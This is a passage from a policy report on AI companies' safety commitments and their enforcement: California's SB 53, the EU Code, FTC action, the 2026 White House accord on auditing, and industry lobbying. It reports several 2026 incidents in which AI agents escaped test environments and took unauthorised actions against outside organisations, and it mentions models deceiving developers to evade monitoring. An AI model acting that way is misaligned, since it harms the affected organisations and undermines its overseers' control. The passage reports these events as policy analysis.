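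| AI Act (EU) | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The most important change in California is that the statute, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework. If xAI's framework still promised to publish test results and the company released another model without them, California's attorney general could take it to court, whereas the worst it faced under the Seoul commitments was criticism.

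SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents. These include the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If death or serious injury is imminent, the company must tell the authorities within 24 hours. OpenAI had said in the Future of Life Institute's survey that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, but California law now requires it to report some of them.

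The law lets companies decide how demanding their frameworks are. Developers must describe how they set thresholds, but the law does not specify where the thresholds should lie or require anyone to stop at them. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause" can hardly break its framework. OpenAI promises less in its document for the new laws than in its voluntary framework, and Stelling and colleagues consider Anthropic's voluntary policy more comprehensive than its compliance document.

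Legislators also softened SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the result "very light-touch". SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a much tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

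In Europe, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation. The Code comes closest to the original Seoul promise. Its signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. The company still makes that judgement, but the AI Office can ask to see the reasoning.

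Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does. Mistral has not published a framework, but the Code requires signatories to send one to the AI Office, so Mistral may have one that the public has not seen. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

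The voluntary frameworks probably made these laws easier to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine texts, including six state bills, the EU Code and the Seoul commitments. It found that all nine required developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce risks. Bills that stayed close to what companies were already doing became law, while the toughest ones failed. Legislators could point to a dozen existing frameworks when a company complained that writing one was impossible. They had no such examples of compulsory outside audits, which California and New York both considered and then removed from their bills. Illinois has since approved SB 315, a law that requires them.

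None of the American laws is entirely secure. The Trump administration regards many state rules on AI as a burden on innovation, and in December 2025 the president ordered that a task force be set up to challenge them in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override burdensome state laws. A federal law could keep the duty to publish a framework, since there is broad agreement on it, or it could remove the state rules and put little in their place.

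### When a broken promise counts as deception

A company can break the law by breaking a promise even where no AI law applies. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) describes a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

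The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then allowing others to see it. Facebook accepted an order to stop, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates it.

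An AI company would be most exposed to a charge of deception if it made a specific false claim about a product on sale. If it advertised that outside experts test every model before release, then sold one they hadn't tested, a hospital or a parent might have chosen the product because of that claim. The case would be weaker for a vague claim, such as being committed to safety, because a reasonable customer would not take it as a fact. It would also be hard to call a promise deceptive after the company had openly withdrawn it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, unless the company had never meant to keep it or had misled people about it while it was in force.

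The Seoul commitments fall in between. They are public and partly specific, but someone choosing a chatbot for homework help has probably never heard of them, so a court might not consider them material. SB 53 avoids this problem by banning false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not any customer relied on them.

### Enforcement so far

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the watchdog behind the Seoul tracker had accused OpenAI of violating the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber abilities as High. According to the watchdog, that rating meant the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for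 long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied. A year earlier this would have been an argument about a company's good faith, but under SB 53 the attorney general can ask a court to settle it.

The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. It is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could be costly and might force changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena is not an accusation, but it allows the FTC to compel answers, while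 the researchers who scored the White House commitments had to rely on what companies published.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission also planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents were being tested when they escaped. But the victims were outside the laboratory, and a broad reading of the exemption would prevent the Commission from acting on some of the year's most serious incidents.

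On 12 November 2026, non-profit organisations including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A court may hesitate to halt development across the industry on that basis, and the remedy they seek goes well beyond making companies keep their promises. If the argument succeeds, executives will have a reason to stop talking about the dangers in public.

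## The 2026 White House accord and the promise of outside audits

The escapes that drew the European Commission's attention were part of a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems without permission. On 29 September, those three companies and three others signed an accord with President Trump and promised in it, among other things, to have outsiders audit their safety controls.

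### Models that got into other organisations' systems

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, but its security researchers later traced the start of the incident to early May, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. In August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had gained internet access by accident during a cybersecurity test, broken into another company's service and made changes there. The cause was a mistake by Irregular, an outside firm involved in the test. Irregular said it was the same type of mistake that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that the model had not broken out of a secure environment. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems during tests, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants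 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Government testers had similar trouble. In July, during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It said that the 19 actions stemmed from a few connected behaviours, but Nolan reports that its researchers still do not fully understand why the models turned to real targets. These cases suggest that the outside testers who are supposed to make AI safer need checking too.

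In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay would have mattered more if the effects had been serious, because a government unaware of a breach cannot find out what the intruder saw or warn affected patients. California's SB 53 would not have fixed the delay, because it requires companies to report certain incidents to the state, not to foreign governments.

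### Four layers of control

The accord began with Meta, one of the companies it covers. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. Administration officials also contributed to the text.

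Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. Two of the largest AI companies therefore have no deadlines under the accord. Their missing signatures are not strong evidence that they oppose outside checks, and Microsoft signed a different pledge on testing in November.

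The name "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" may mislead. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so the accord concerns the frontier models that companies are training and selling now, not only the far more capable systems that OpenAI's superalignment team was meant to study.

The text fits on one page. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) relays most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company should put in place:

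1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the authority to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
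4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the teams and the auditors and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The passage about hacking answers the summer's incidents directly. The four layers do not include telling the victims.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now there are no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that someone would oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. Asked about outside scrutiny, Trump said it was very hard for somebody to "get into these models" because they are so complex, although the accord he had just signed calls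 for external auditors.

In mid-October the White House's AI task force adopted its charter and commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI, a period that ends in mid-February 2027 if it began with the charter. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the task force gives the companies an outside body to answer to. It can summon and question them, which meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability, but the accord gives it no sanctions.

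### The case for starting with a voluntary accord

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. It went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, while Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. California and New York had both dropped compulsory audits from their bills. A voluntary accord may therefore bring audits to six leading developers sooner than a federal law would.

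Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president presented the accord as part of a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that companies need room to innovate, including room to invent better ways to make models safe. A detailed law written in 2026 might require a monitoring method that is out of date by 2028, whereas a company can replace its controls as soon as it has better ones.

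Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it a start, and said the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion". By contrast, Basu writes that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as "mission accomplished" and credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility".

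Critics doubted that companies would restrain themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" when better models will make incidents more serious. Alex Pascal, director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The text of the accord deals with each company's responsibility for its own technology and does nothing to slow that race.

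The voluntary safety frameworks served as a trial run for legislation, and the accord would be more valuable in that role than as a replacement for legislation. Audits at six companies could show that auditing is workable, as long as legislators can find out what the auditors did. However, Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Congress may find it easier not to legislate while an accord is in place.

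Courts could still impose consequences in the meantime. In a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, the claimants allege that OpenAI violated a Californian law against computer fraud and that the autonomy of its agents is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale prospectus that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Companies that expect to be sued have reason to want good auditors but also to keep the auditors' criticisms out of writing.

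### The deadlines agreed in December

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates, citing a White House statement. xAI has become part of SpaceX, which now takes its place.

| Due | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to keep watch on the safety of its models |
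| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to bring an independent board committee together to check that it is complying |

None of these dates had arrived by early December 2026, so it is too soon to judge whether any company has complied.

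The deadlines make the accord easier to check than it was in September. A company will either have hired an auditor by December 31 or not, which is a clearer test than most of the 2023 White House pledges allowed. The quality of the work is harder to judge, because the companies need "robust" controls, and one might consider weekly checks of its test records robust while another insists on software that cuts off a model within seconds. The last deadline is less strict than the others, because a company that aims to hold a board meeting in January but holds it in April has arguably kept its word.

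Some tasks are also in an odd order, with companies required to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a board committee that meets in January would probably have no completed audit to discuss. This is a reasonable way to begin if the auditors help expose gaps early, but the January meeting should not count as proof that anyone has tested the controls.

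The same text has to suit six quite different companies. SpaceX also builds rockets, so its board committee would oversee AI within a much larger business. Nvidia develops models but is best known for chips, and audits of its own models do not cover the models its customers train on those chips. The accord does not define "independent", so it is unclear whether OpenAI's existing Safety and Security Committee qualifies, given that the company's nonprofit and corporate boards overlap.

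The accord may change little for some signatories. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. Anthropic, for example, had promised a yearly outside check of its procedures. The accord could change more for other signatories, since most of the safety frameworks that SaferAI scored received no points for involving internal auditors. All six signatories have published frameworks, so a later comparison could show which of them added auditing only after signing.

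The accord is weakest on public verification. Only the roadmap has to be announced. Under the agreed deadlines, a company need not name its auditor, describe what the auditor may examine or publish the findings. The signatories nonetheless claim that the four layers will give customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". The FTC could at least act against a company that falsely told customers it had independent audits.

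### What makes an audit informative

An audit can catch things that a company has missed or would prefer not to see. How much an outsider can learn from it depends first on who chose the auditor. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and can replace it with a more lenient one. Financial audits have the same problem, because companies pay for their own. Since 2002, US law has made a committee of a listed company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for appointing the financial auditor and setting its pay. The AI companies could easily do the same, because they have already agreed to have board committees. Under the accord, the committee receives the auditor's reports but has no stated role in choosing the auditor.

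Good candidates may be scarce, as Anthropic had already noted about reviewers for its risk reports, and six companies now have to find auditors within the same few weeks. Firms that already test models for these companies have the right skills, but they could end up assessing their own work. For example, if Irregular audited Meta's controls on cybersecurity tests, it would have to examine its own mistake. The White House's wording adds to this risk. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", but an auditor who runs the monitoring is in a poor position to judge it.

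An auditor's access matters as much as its independence. An auditor who sees only a company's written policies can confirm that they exist, but needs test records, reports of past incidents and conversations with the engineers to find out whether they work. In its October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw examples withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Engineers also have to feel safe answering an auditor's questions, and OpenAI's dismissal of METR's technical contact may have made that harder.

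An auditor also needs a standard to measure against, and the companies are writing their own. Suppose a company decides that staff must review the records of every model test within a week. The auditor picks 200 tests, finds that staff reviewed 196 of them on time, and reports that the control is operating as intended. That report would be accurate even if a model had spent six days inside a hospital's computers before anyone looked. The regular meetings that the signatories promised could produce a common standard, which would at least let outsiders compare the companies. But six competitors might settle on whatever the least careful of them already does, so a government body or independent experts should have a say in the standard.

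Publishing audit results would let readers notice a weak standard. A company has good reason to withhold the details of its defences, but it can disclose the auditor's name, the period covered, the standard used, the main failures and what it has done about them without helping a thief. Anthropic's rules for the reviewers of its risk reports are one possible model. Without such disclosure, a statement that an auditor found the controls satisfactory adds little to the company's own assurance.

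Someone must also be able to act on a bad report. If an auditor discovers in March that a company's monitoring does not cover its newest model, which is due for release in April, the company can promise to fix the problem later and release the model on time. None of the four layers requires it to delay the release. The board committee should ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord sets no deadline and gives the committee no veto. OpenAI's safety committee can already stop a release, which shows that a company can agree to such a power. Auditors probably should not have it, since they would then share responsibility for the company's decisions and have a reason to defend them later.

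All six companies also signed the Seoul commitments, so an auditor could check whether a company has applied its risk thresholds to each new release. The new accord would then be a way to enforce the Seoul commitments, though the signatories have not said they intend this.

### The federal review that the public cannot see

The US government has a separate arrangement for examining models before release. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. He had withdrawn an earlier version a few weeks before, when technology leaders had already gathered for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). The law firm Jones Walker thinks the government hid the disagreement behind the delay, without resolving it, by scaling back the provision most demanding of industry. That provision became an instruction to design a voluntary review framework by 1 August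 (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026).

Officials presented the framework to a small group of companies on 4 August, which agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it. People familiar with the framework told Nolan that a developer can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. The government then keeps the model in a secure environment and records who uses it, and the developer's staff have limited access. Limiting staff access could be useful, because companies often start using a powerful model internally before outsiders have tested it.

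The framework reportedly covers models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition. It also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. These include the Chinese models that worry US officials most, though a voluntary American review would have had little influence over their developers.

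Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, called the framework a "rulebook" that cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. On 9 September it and 27 other organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the document (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories range from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen. They accept that the government may need to keep some parts secret, but they argue that the public cannot question a process it cannot see, that smaller developers are at a disadvantage against rivals who know the rules, and that Congress needs the framework to write its own.

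There is a good argument for letting the government test models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that federal agencies have classified intelligence and expertise in weapons that no private company can match. A commercial auditor would not know which parts of a biological weapon are hardest to make, and the government could hardly publish a test that reveals them. This justifies keeping the tests secret, but it does not justify hiding which models are covered or who makes the decision.

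The accord and the federal review have nearly opposite weaknesses. Anyone can read the accord, but the company picks the auditor and may keep the results private. In the federal review, the company does not choose the examiner, but the public cannot read the rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thinks the review is turning into a "de facto licensing regime". The review is formally voluntary, but companies that saw the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic may hesitate to refuse.

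### The Paris Call

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", so a company can decide that a particular model does not need it. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so the White House accord's December dates are more demanding.

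The Paris Call goes further than the accord in one respect, because its signatories also promised to share alerts about serious incidents. This promise might have helped Australia in June if OpenAI had already made it and considered the breach serious. But the promise has no deadline, so OpenAI could have sent the alert in September and still claimed to have kept its word.

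## How critics and defenders judge the companies' sincerity

A promise as loose as those in the Paris Call suits both companies that want to make AI safer and companies that mainly want good publicity. Critics suspect that companies make many AI commitments mainly for publicity and partly to keep governments from passing laws. Outsiders can judge sincerity only indirectly, by comparing what companies say about regulation with what they ask legislators for and what they are willing to pay.

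### Ethics as a substitute for law

The political scientist Ben Wagner made an early version of the charge in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018). He argued that governments unable or unwilling to regulate technology were turning to ethics as the easier option, so that "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation'". He describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She took no responsibility for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and blamed the British government. Talking about ethics let her discuss the company's good intentions rather than the more pressing question of whether someone had broken the law.

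Wagner accepts that many people working on technology ethics are serious, and offers six tests for recognising serious work. A company or government should involve outsiders early and regularly, submit to independent oversight, explain its decisions, and maintain a stable list of values with reasons for choosing them. It should not use ethics to replace fundamental rights, and it should state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. An outsider can apply most of these tests without knowing whether anyone at the company is sincere. Google's 2018 weapons ban would fail at least the tests of oversight and stability. Anthropic's current safety policy does better on explanation and somewhat better on oversight, but it has changed too often to count as stable.

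Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of 52 experts whom the European Commission chose to write its ethics guidelines for AI, published in April 2019. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) warned of ethical debates that serve to delay, avoid or replace regulation. According to *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, 26 of the 52 experts represented industry, 23 from companies and three from lobbying associations. Only four were specialists in ethics.

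The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They ran several workshops and proposed four:

- research on autonomous weapons
- the scoring of citizens by the state
- automated identification of people by their faces
- AI systems that hide what they are

Industry members then pressed to have the term removed, and the published guidelines contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Under the guidelines, developers should weigh and document tensions between principles. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google and Microsoft, had made sure the term disappeared. The lobby group's head declined to comment.

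Academics also pressed for cuts. The group dropped a section on long-term risks, such as AI that escapes human control, after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if it stayed. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

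Later events only partly support his fear that ethics would replace law. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Three of the four red lines therefore became law in some form, but the Act does not cover military AI. Work on the guidelines may still have delayed legislation. The expert group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but it suspended that discussion in November 2018 for fear of missing the guidelines' deadline.

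### Research that companies pay for

Metzinger also accused companies of funding academic ethics research to create an illusion of action, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to measure how common such funding was. They searched the websites and CVs of every tenure-track research professor of computer science at Stanford, Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto for signs of funding from 14 large technology companies.

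One study found 49 professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015, and could establish the funding of 33. Nineteen of the 33 had received grants or awards directly from one of the companies. The number rose to 32 when the study also counted support during graduate study and past jobs, including internships and consultancy. Of the 17 opinion articles on AI and society it examined in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had at least one author with a financial tie.

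Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of AI ethics research with the tobacco industry's funding of science. From the 1950s, tobacco companies paid for thousands of scientific papers while steering money away from research on the health effects of smoking. The industry's lawyers often chose the projects, and some of the money went to research on whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. The public learned of the motives only when lawsuits forced the release of internal documents in the 1990s. No comparable documents exist for AI ethics, so Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies intend to manipulate anyone. They argue that researchers who need grants will drift towards questions that funders like, for example by treating fairness as a mathematical problem and not asking whether a company should sell the product.

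The figures are weaker evidence than they first appear. In the same tables, 48 of the 83 AI professors whose funding was known (58%) had also received company money directly, the same share as among the ethics researchers, so companies may simply fund AI research in general. The study also does not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, and its four universities are among the richest and best connected in the field. But it shows that a government would struggle to find an AI ethics adviser without industry ties at these universities. Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru's paper is more direct evidence that a company may resist unwelcome findings, although she was an employee, not an outside academic.

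### The reply to the critics

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts that ethics washing is common but thinks some of its critics have overreacted. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she argues that they mistakenly treat ethics as a communications strategy, see it as an alternative to political organising, and dismiss moral philosophy as an ivory-tower pursuit. She regards ethics as a method of inquiry that people can use to question any arrangement, including self-regulation.

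Her reply works well against a blanket dismissal of ethics. Objecting to an ethics board because it gives the people affected by a product no say is itself an ethical argument. Metzinger's red lines also came from ethical debate, and they were stricter than anything industry wanted. Her argument is a weaker defence of the companies, because showing that ethics is valuable does not show that a particular ethics board is.

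For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics. A single verdict on the industry would therefore be too harsh on some companies and too lenient on others. Green (2021) suggests that the real dispute is over what ethics requires and who gets to define it, since no company says it opposes being ethical.

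### When a promise carries information

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and it binds nobody. A costly signal is an action that someone with different intentions would lose too much by copying. Onora O'Neill's shop that takes back socks without asking questions sends such a signal, because a shop selling bad socks would lose money on the policy.

Suppose two AI companies look identical from outside, but one is sincere and would delay an unsafe model even without a promise, while the other would release it. A public promise would earn either company $10 million in goodwill, and each would make the promise if that exceeded the cost.

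| Promise | Cost to the sincere company | Cost to the insincere company | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a list of principles | $1 million | $1 million | Both |
| Give money to a university ethics centre | $8 million | $8 million | Both |
| Let an outside body block unsafe releases | $4 million | $15 million | Only the sincere company |

Outsiders cannot use the list of principles to tell the sincere company from the insincere one, because both companies publish such a list. The gift costs eight times as much and is just as uninformative. The outside veto is informative because it costs the insincere company more, through lost sales from every model the outside body would block. The sincere company gains $6 million by accepting the veto, while the insincere one would lose $5 million.

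Real signals separate sincere companies from insincere ones less clearly. The insincere company would also accept a veto if the goodwill were worth $20 million, perhaps because governments bought only from companies that accepted one. If all 50 sincere companies and ten of 50 insincere ones made a promise, an outsider who saw a company make it should raise their estimate of the chance that the company was sincere from 50% to about 83%. Refusing is also ambiguous, since a sincere company might be too short of money to take the risk.

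By this standard, Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is stronger evidence of sincerity than most of the White House scores, because a company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the terms.

### What companies asked legislators for

Lobbying is a useful test of sincerity because companies often do it out of public view, where they have less goodwill to earn. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and that Anthropic spent $720,000. But the forms list the bills a company lobbied on without stating whether it supported or opposed them, so letters and leaks are more informative.

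The clearest mismatch between companies' public statements and their lobbying concerns the EU's AI Act. In May 2023 Sam Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. The following month, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default. The final Act does not treat them that way, though it places separate duties on the most capable models. OpenAI's position was defensible, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants, and the second use is much riskier. But anyone who heard only the Senate testimony would have had a misleading picture of what the company wanted. Mistral also lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, then signed the Seoul commitments six months later.

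California's SB 1047 was another test of the companies' sincerity in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for amendments that would make it less strict, including limits on the state's power to act before harm occurred. After legislators adopted many of its suggestions, Anthropic wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill, but this didn't guarantee good conduct, since xAI then finished its own safety framework six months late.

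In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder law that replaced it. OpenAI had asked the governor to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. That would have spared OpenAI duplicate paperwork, a reasonable aim, but also weakened California's ability to enforce its own rules.

The companies differed most over federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep it. Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

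A company can sincerely support regulation and still want one national rule, since 50 different laws would burden a small company more than a large one. Whether its support is sincere depends on what would replace the state laws. The 2025 ban on those laws offered no replacement, so a company that had publicly asked for regulation would have found it hard to explain supporting the ban. According to The Spokesman-Review, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied aggressively against state safety rules across the country, arguing that the rules could slow innovation and help China.

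### Money in the 2026 elections

The dispute moved into the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national framework. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker by the writer Molly White, lists gifts of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, but the gift still shows what one of the company's most senior people wants.

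The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, on condition that none of it goes towards electing candidates (Anthropic, 2026). This condition may matter less than it seems, because the gift could free other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei himself also gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

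Published totals differ because they measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts donations, including those to non-profits. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) and Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) report committee spending.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center | Donations from AI companies, executives and investors, as of September | Over $180 million |
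| Stan, citing White's tracker | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Gage | Spending by AI-focused super PACs to 6 November | $72.3 million |
| Sledge | Spending by the two main networks in the primaries | $50.7 million |
| Citation Needed | Spending by Leading the Future's network in 50 races | $37.6 million |

Gage counts $44.4 million in spending by committees that favour stronger rules and $27.9 million by their opponents. The larger sum includes groups backed by teachers' unions and Democratic donors, who also distrust Anthropic's influence. Citation Needed attributes almost $10 million more to Leading the Future alone than Gage counts for all the opponents of stronger rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The only figure here for Meta's own committees comes from an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026),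 which had recorded $1.9 million in spending by late June.

In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, Stan reported. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on safety frameworks. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future says it supports New York's RAISE Act, yet it has spent money opposing Bores, the law's author. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) explains the apparent contradiction. Bores had wanted a tougher law, and the network backed it only after the governor had secured weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties. The amount the network spent against Bores is therefore better evidence of its aims than its support for the final law. CNBC also found Leading the Future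 and Public First Action closer than their advertisements suggest. Both want some safeguards, and the head of Public First Action would accept pre-emption as part of a comprehensive federal law.

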